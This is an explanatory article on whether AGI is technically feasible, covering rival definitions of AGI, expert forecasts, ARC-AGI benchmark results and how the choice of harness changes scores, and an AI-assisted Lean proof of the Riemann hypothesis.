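# Technical obstacles to artificial general intelligence: versatility, data demands and the cost of fail-safes

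## What counts as artificial general intelligence, and what would make it infeasible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks a person can. A chess engine, by contrast, is a narrow system, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. For decades AGI was a distant aim that few researchers worked on directly. That changed with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, translate, program and answer exam questions without a separate design for each task.

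Researchers disagree about whether such models can grow into AGI, and about whether they already have. Doubters point to versatility (competence across many kinds of task, including kinds the system wasn't prepared for), to the data and computation needed for each gain, and to the lack of reliable safeguards. Some older doubts now look mistaken. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem.

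### How a present system is made and run

Nearly every system in this debate is built around a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Software first splits text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, giving more weight to tokens that are relevant to the prediction (in "the river burst its bank", "river" is relevant to "bank"). A second operation transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

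The layers' computations depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training sets. At the start of pre-training the weights are random, and so are the predictions. A training program feeds in text, looks up the probability *p* that the model assigned to the token that came next, and computes a penalty, −ln *p*. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50 per cent chance and 4.6 if it gave it 1 per cent. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

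Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to reason. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at an equation or a piece of code, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful sequences of tokens more probable and the failed ones less so. Developers don't have to write out worked solutions, but they do need a checker, which is easy to supply for algebra and hard to supply for a business plan.

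Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. The model predicts one token, adds it to the input and repeats. Its weights normally stay fixed, so a conversation doesn't change the model itself. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the request, any documents and its own output so far. A harness is software that feeds the model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, such as running a program or clicking a button. A published score reflects both the model and the harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent on a test of unfamiliar puzzles with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

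### Four definitions and what each would accept as proof

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, treat this as the standard from which later definitions slipped. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

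Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment (scaled so that it never exceeds 1), and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, but every environment counts for something. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is an ideal and not a test, and it sets no mark above which an agent is "general".

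Legg has since described a test he would accept. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as the transcript *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Testers would assemble a wide battery of such tasks, with human scores for each. If a system matched people on all of them, and determined effort turned up no new task on which it did worse, Legg would call it AGI for all practical purposes. The search for new tasks matters more than the battery, because a developer can train a system for known tasks but not for ones that have yet to be found.

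François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill on novel tasks, not as performance, according to the summary in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). By this definition, a system that plays a game superbly after a million rounds has skill but may have little intelligence. Proving intelligence would require a record of what the system had already seen, how much it had practised and how skilled it became. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzles, cautions against reading even a perfect score on them as proof of AGI.

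OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Showing that a system meets this definition requires evidence about jobs. OpenAI's GDPval test comes close, covering tasks from 44 occupations, but each task is a single assignment, not a job held for months. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter piece, points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials for Astra. The same piece traces a second, purely financial threshold. According to press reports, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026 the two companies rewrote the deal so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments no longer depend on technical progress.

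The last of the four definitions comes from psychometrics. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed that an AGI should match the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence based on a century of test results, and gave equal weight to ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60. These totals are now out of date, but the uneven scores across abilities are still informative. The models scored high on abilities that rely on knowledge and lowest on storing new long-term memories, as one would expect of models with fixed weights. To qualify as an AGI under this definition, a system would have to do well across all ten abilities, because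 extra skill in mathematics cannot make up for an inability to store memories.

The four definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. Aguilera Briones tested them on a common claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under performance-based definitions but not under the psychometric or skill-acquisition ones, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and the skill-acquisition result in particular relies on puzzle scores that newer systems have surpassed. The disagreement among the definitions does not depend on those scores, because the definitions measure different things, and better data on one will not show whether a machine meets another.

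### Three meanings of "infeasible"

People who call AGI infeasible may be making any of three claims, and the evidence against one can leave another untouched.

The most sweeping claim is that AGI is impossible in principle because no machine of any design could have a person's versatility. Anyone who holds this has to explain what a brain does that no other physical system could. The claim has little support in the professional literature. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence conceded in the report of its 2025 panel on the future of research (AAAI, 2025) that nobody can yet build an embodied agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. In the chapter on such agents, it nonetheless found that "there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to building one.

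A narrower claim is that present architectures cannot reach AGI. On this view, a transformer trained as described above will fall short whatever the budget, and something new is needed first. In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as quoted in Fortune (2025). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disagreed in April 2026. Asked how far text models can go, he said "it is going to go to AGI" in an interview that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

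One working example would refute the claim that present architectures cannot reach AGI, but repeated failures could not prove it, because the next model might succeed. Its defenders therefore need to identify a limitation in the design that more scale would not remove. They also need to define "present". LeCun spoke of *just* scaling up, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning and elaborate harnesses with stores of notes. Sceptics can treat these additions as the new ingredient while optimists treat them as more of the same, and both will say that events have proved them right. The Russian article *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, which lists continual learning, models of the surrounding world, decision-making and the formation of new concepts as weak points of current systems. Genewein reports no agreement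 among researchers on whether existing architectures can overcome them.

The most modest claim is that nobody can yet build AGI at an acceptable cost and with acceptable reliability. This claim does not depend on a barrier of principle or a flaw in the transformer, but it applies only to the time at which it is made. Genewein's figures show how quickly the part about cost can become outdated. He estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of training algorithms three- to sixfold a year. He projects that a task needing $1 billion of computation today may need $1,000 in ten years, a millionfold drop. That projection is, if anything, cautious by his own rates, since even the lower ones combine to 4.5-fold a year, or more than three millionfold over a decade. The assumption that these rates will hold for ten more years is doubtful, and Genewein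 names the pressures against them: a shortage of good data, diminishing returns to larger models and the limits of physical infrastructure.

Cheap computation does not guarantee reliability. A system may solve a problem nine times out of ten at very little cost and still be useless if the tenth attempt crashes a train. An argument about price alone therefore rebuts only half of this claim.

### Who expects what

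The best-known evidence of professional doubt is the survey that accompanied the AAAI panel's report of March 2025. Of those who answered the question on AGI, 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

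The 76 per cent figure supports the architectural claim, because the question was about scaling up current AI approaches of every kind. It is often misread as a verdict on language models or on AGI itself. Respondents also chose which topics to answer (about 55 per cent took the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on embodied AI), so the 76 per cent is probably not a share of all 475. Many respondents thought current approaches lacked symbolic techniques, meaning explicit logic and rules. When asked what minimum share of these techniques human-level reasoning would require, 61.8 per cent said at least half. The panel also listed shortcomings in long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory (the memory of particular events) and causal reasoning, according to The Decoder.

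The survey is also old for this field. Since then, several laboratory heads have brought forward their predicted dates for AGI. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, estimated that it was five to ten years away. By autumn 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His list of missing capabilities, which includes continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning, overlaps heavily with the panel's. He and the sceptics of 2025 therefore disagree less about what is missing than about how long it will take to develop.

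In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg described a scale from "minimal" AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, to "full" AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, up to new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In late November Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate to 65 per cent, after a run of scientific results that included the Riemann proof. The Russian report omits the word "minimal", but the new figure presumably refers to minimal AGI, as the earlier 50 per cent did.

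Larger surveys of experts have given much later dates. One that Aguilera Briones cites put the median arrival of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047, with a 10 per cent chance by 2027. The same experts gave the full automation of labour a 50 per cent chance by 2116. The two outcomes are similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

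In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. These results are a good reason to discount late forecasts for AGI somewhat. They are weaker evidence about the last steps to AGI, because a forecaster can be right about the pace of progress so far and wrong about whether continual learning will be solved at the same pace.

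By November some forecasters had changed their estimates substantially. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that a system able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under".

### The dispute over whether AGI is already here

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argued that AGI already exists. According to their critics, they based much of their case on benchmark results and on success in the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar claim on a podcast in the middle of the year, saying that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 had all reached AGI at about the same time, according to TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'*.

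Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied to Chen in *Nature* and at greater length online. They argue that a benchmark tests a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and that developers increasingly train on the tests themselves or on close imitations. A high score may then disappear when conditions change slightly. They cite medical studies in which models kept answering accurately with key inputs missing, yet became unstable under small changes. This is their strongest point, and it can be checked for each system. Their economic evidence, which has dated faster, includes analyses of workplace tasks from 2023 and an estimate that AI will add no more than 0.66 per cent to productivity over ten years. That estimate is a forecast, not a measurement of what the systems of 2026 can do.

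They also object to judging intelligence by behaviour. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs with people from photographs without, and extend this to new pictures, yet nobody credits them with abstract thought. In one comparison, language models mostly matched human ratings of news sources but gave confident verdicts where people held back for lack of evidence. But the definition they treat as the original standard, Legg and Hutter's, is itself about behaviour. It measures goals achieved, regardless of how. Under that definition, a difference in mechanism matters only if it leads to failure in some environment. The news ratings show such a failure, in the handling of uncertainty, and the pigeon example suggests there may be others.

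The September claims had less argument behind them. At the briefing before Astra's launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to a press report cited in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". A week after the launch, the AGI Society noted that neither man had named a definition or a test. Legg called such declarations premature.

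The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, then assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed over the years, from Turing's imitation game to the "coffee test" and robotics benchmarks. It found that none of these tests is generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on several of them. The available scores are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer and 41.4 per cent on one of automating work. The society also cautioned that feats spread over several systems do not add up to one general system, because OpenAI had credited a proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, to a different and stronger internal model. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed a stricter test,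 listing ten very different tasks and agreeing that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk announced on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. The strength of his objection depends on the definition of AGI. Driving involves pursuing goals in an environment, as Legg and Hutter require, and it is paid work, which is what OpenAI's charter considers. The 20 hours are a measure of learning efficiency, which is Chollet's criterion. The example barely counts under the definition from Hendrycks and his co-authors, because their battery tests cognition and does not include driving.

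## Can current systems solve problems of a kind they have never met?

When a language model is trained on trillions of tokens, its training data includes most of the exam questions, coding exercises and logic puzzles that anyone might use to test it, or close variants of them. The model can score well on these by recall, or by interpolation, which means combining the solutions of similar problems. Neither method works on a problem unlike anything in the training data, and a machine as versatile as a person would have to handle many such problems. Sceptics therefore give little weight to most benchmark results and look at how models do on tasks that are new to them.

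Chollet made the case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he set out his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Skill alone is poor evidence, he argued, because developers can buy it. They can write knowledge of the task into the program, or they can give the program practically unlimited practice, as they did with Go. Without its weighting terms, his formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks that the system learns to do:

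difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty is high when the practice examples reveal little of the solution. Long practice and strategies supplied by the programmer both lower a system's rating. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate the terms exactly, so Chollet also built a practical test. It limits experience by giving only a few examples of each task. It also limits the advantage of prior knowledge by using tasks that need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and counting.

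### From grids to games

That test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of small coloured "before" and "after" grids, and the solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. In a puzzle that Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) discuss in *PotARCin*, every row of a 3×3 grid contains one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row in the answer.

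ARC-AGI-1 remained largely unsolved for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winning competition entry of 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models scored little better than smaller ones. Scores rose in 2024, when competitors began briefly training a model on each puzzle's examples before it answered. This raised the best result to 53.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and o3 made further progress by producing long chains of intermediate reasoning.

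ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules that build on one another and symbols whose meaning depends on context. People needed about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the older set. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24 per cent under tight limits on computing power, but that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent by February 2026. The survey also reports that the average person solved 60 per cent of the puzzles. The 100 per cent usually quoted for humans is based on panels of people, who could solve every puzzle.

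Vahdati and colleagues found that every type of system, from program search to neural networks, scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and concluded that they all shared a fundamental weakness in combining rules. Scores since then have undermined that conclusion. By November 2026 the best model in ARC Prize's *Results* scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

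Those high scores are not clear evidence of reasoning, though. When ARC Prize checked Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the puzzles' own number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also describes how a developer could prepare a model without access to the private puzzles, by having it write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few private puzzles would be unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both sets, whether or not developers intended it.

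### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 hand-made games. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to learn the controls and the goal by acting, then use that knowledge in later levels, which add complications. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar icons. To keep one game from giving away another, the designers treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

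Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have largely different rules. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished, so the claim that humans can solve all the games means that some people can solve each one. In a post about its own results, OpenAI put the average tester's score at 48 per cent.

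The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level it is

(*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the machine's number of actions and *h* is a human baseline. If a person needs 10 actions and the machine 100, the score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1 per cent. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the last makes up a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. The squaring penalises players that need a great many moves. The two best entries in a 2025 preview of the games had searched as widely as they could for a winning combination, though not blindly, since the winner learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The worked case is only an illustration, because in official runs ARC Prize stops a machine once it has used five times the median person's actions on a level.

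Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score doesn't reflect how long a model reasons between moves or how much practice it had in training. It measures only one part of Chollet's ratio, the experience a player needs within the new game.

ARC Prize changed the scoring rule soon after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the original baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and that a level could earn at most 100 per cent. The revised paper of April 2026 uses a baseline that is easier to beat, the median among the people who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if an even number completed it. A level can now earn up to 115 per cent, so a quick level can partly make up for a slow one, but the total for a game is still capped at 100. The changes made no practical difference to the launch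 results, in which the best model scored 0.37 per cent under the old rule and 0.50 under the new one.

### How earlier models failed

Later models did little better at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models to find out why.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and the key that applied the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two actions and scored zero. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, which led them to waste moves on the wrong ideas. GPT-5.5, for example, treated ls20, a game about key combinations,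 as a version of the arcade game Breakout.

A model could even complete a level without learning its rules, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59. The game has two characters and two target outlines, and the player can switch between the characters. Opus wrongly inferred that clicking teleported the active character, but it could still win the first level despite this mistake, and did so in 37 actions. The second level required the player to push things and match shapes. Building on its earlier mistake, Opus inferred that clicking on a target would "fill" it, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04 per cent for the game because the first level carries little weight.

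Whereas Opus committed to a wrong theory, GPT-5.5 failed to commit to any. In ka59 it correctly identified the two outlines and the second character, but never settled on a plan that used them. In another game it identified the central mechanism, a mirror effect, but went on considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The models' scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

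The diagnosis has weaknesses. AI coding agents read the logs first, although people then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize ran it in a separate mode that prompted it for explanations. Some of the indecision may have come from the test set-up, which made it hard for certain models to retain their earlier reasoning.

### Two harnesses, two scores

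A public dispute over the test's set-up began in July 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. Only the text of its replies carried over to the next turn, so a model that wrote down only its move had to work out afresh each time how the game worked.

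OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of two changes. One setting kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of cutting it off. With both enabled, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The model also solved all six levels of cd82, the paint game, in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

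Chollet accepted most of the objection. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize had good reason to draw the line there. A harness that researchers at Duke University developed on three public games raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at zero on another. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a harness into which the foundation had built as much human knowledge as possible reached 95.3 per cent on the public games, while OpenClaw, an adapted general-purpose agent harness, reached 5.2 per cent. Most of the intelligence behind the higher score came from the people who wrote the harness.

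When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which also cost less to run.

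| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve when reasoning is switched off, so much of the adapter's gain presumably comes from a fuller record of the game. The table also shows that OpenAI gained little by quoting its best results.

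The adapter's figure is the better guide to whether a model can handle an unfamiliar problem, because it shows how well Astra can work out a new game when it remembers what it has done. Human testers were in much the same position, since they could remember their thoughts between moves. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can decide at every move what will be worth knowing later, because the model loses whatever it fails to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage this, and the shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies.

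Only Astra's score on the Standard harness is suitable for measuring progress since July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months, which is still an eightfold increase. Comparisons with the launch scores are less exact because the system prompt has changed. ARC Prize announced the new prompt in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a thread about a model that scored 1.5 per cent, because GPT and Gemini models had responded to the old one differently from the other models.

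In the adapter runs, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so slow players who gave up did not raise it. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep needing much more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

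Astra's notes suggest that it managed this by reducing each game to its own shorthand, with coordinates for the objects, rules for how they interacted and a list of planned moves. In a separate experiment, in which it could run code, it wrote a solver for a maze game and then extended it to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize keeps that experiment apart from the comparison with people, who had no such tool.

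### Do the new scores refute the doubt?

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent in November 2026, and models from Google and Anthropic were close behind. ARC Prize does not name the harness in its results table, but the 99.95 per cent listed there for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score.

| Model (month of 2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
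| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

These results are hard to explain by recall. The designers wrote the games from scratch, kept the test set private and made its rules unlike those of the public examples. Systems that could only retrieve and blend old solutions should have kept failing. Astra was working out unfamiliar games from a handful of moves within five months of ARC Prize's own April paper, which had argued that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and a way to check answers.

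Still, the games may have been less unfamiliar than they look. Games with a definite win are well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since its release. They could train on thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones. The bottom rows of the table are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines, are almost level on both sets of grid puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Skill with the puzzles evidently does not bring skill with the games. Special training could explain the gap, but so could a difference in harness or in general ability that the puzzles no longer detect.

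Tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 provide more direct evidence. The model scored 30.16 per cent in July, almost four times the previous record, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize credited the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Guanghan Ning then tried the model on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved far less there over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

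Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although his test is one small benchmark of a model that the newest ones have far outscored, and it cannot show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, Chollet's measure of efficiency would count thousands of practice games as well as the moves in the new one, and a model that needed all of them learns more slowly than its action count suggests. Human testers also had years of experience, some of it with video games. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure the prior experience of models or people, so Astra's lead over the median person is a lead in playing new games, not necessarily in learning from scratch.

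Another objection is that the games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one well-chosen experiment can settle what a key does. In a hospital or an office, a good decision can turn out badly by chance, and a person may need many cases to tell a rule from a coincidence. In the games, nothing happens between the player's moves, and there is always a definite goal, though the player has to discover it. In many real problems, part of the work is deciding what would count as a solution. Astra's shorthand of coordinates and rules works well where a few exact rules govern everything, but that is little evidence that it would work in situations nobody can describe so neatly.

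ARC Prize has much the same reservation. It called Astra's results a major milestone and a step change in capability, but cautioned that the games have "a tightly bounded scope and format" and lack the open-endedness of the real world. "We lack evidence to call this AGI yet," wrote Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, as quoted by TNW. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark, which is fair on the adapter figure. But Astra scored no higher than the model it replaced on the general index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis used at the time, and it did worse in areas such as customer support for banks and reasoning over long documents. The firm released a harder version of the index the next day, so that comparison was soon out of date, but it shows that a huge gain on new games can leave performance on ordinary work almost unchanged.

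Current systems can therefore do more than recall and interpolate in small worlds with exact rules. ARC-AGI-3 does not test messier problems, so it remains doubtful whether they can do the same there.

### Whether an inferred rule becomes a skill

A person who has understood a puzzle's rule can usually do more than fill in the answer. They can explain the rule, spot a wrong answer or make up a new example. Beger and colleagues, at the Santa Fe Institute, tested whether models can do the same. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, they asked models to do five things:

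- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five further pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair that does;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before".

Three of the five models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way. When a model had to pass every test, each of the five models' scores fell by 25 to 52 percentage points, to between 21 and 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote, the scores fell to between 1 and 8 per cent.

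Part of that drop occurs simply because passing five tests in a row is harder than passing one. More telling are the cases Beger and colleagues examined in which a model had written a correct program for the rule but then given a wrong answer on another test. On the public puzzles, the wrong answer matched the output of the model's own program only 21.1 per cent of the time, so the models had usually stated the right rule and then failed to follow it. Success was also inconsistent. On 15 of 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests, it failed at least one of ten repeat trials with fresh examples.

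The team left a formal comparison with people for later, and checked only that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way. Many people who see a puzzle's rule at once could not write a program for it, so it may be unreasonable to expect a person to score perfectly on all five tests. Some puzzles also allow more than one reasonable rule, so a model may lose marks for consistently following a rule other than the intended one. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort to save computation.

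All five models are also older than Astra, which succeeded across nearly the whole ARC-AGI-3 test set. Those games already require some reuse of rules, since later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones, and Opus 4.7 failed to carry over what it had learned in the game ka59. Using a rule to judge other people's mistakes is a different task, and the older models did it poorly. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of the wrong answers people had given. Running the five tests on Astra or GPT-6.2 would show whether that weakness persists.

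## Why are the same systems strong in mathematics and weak at physical and open-ended work?

Mathematics, like the ARC-AGI-3 games, has exact rules and definite results, and AI systems have advanced faster in it than in almost any other field. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored less than half as well on a test of automating work. No car can yet drive itself in all conditions. The leading explanation is that trial-and-error training works best where attempts take few resources and a program can tell success from failure.

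### The Riemann proof

Prime numbers thin out as numbers get bigger, and a formula estimates how many lie below any given number. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Bernhard Riemann tied the error in that estimate to the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs where it equals zero. Some zeros fall at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the others are complex numbers with a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the estimate is as accurate as it could be, and its error for primes up to *x* grows no faster than √*x* · ln *x*.

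On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof he had developed in about six weeks with an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He published the argument as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs, with no version for human readers.

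A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of a proof against basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes. If the kernel accepts the code, the code proves the theorem stated at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this theorem matches the intended problem and that the proof contains no extra assumptions.

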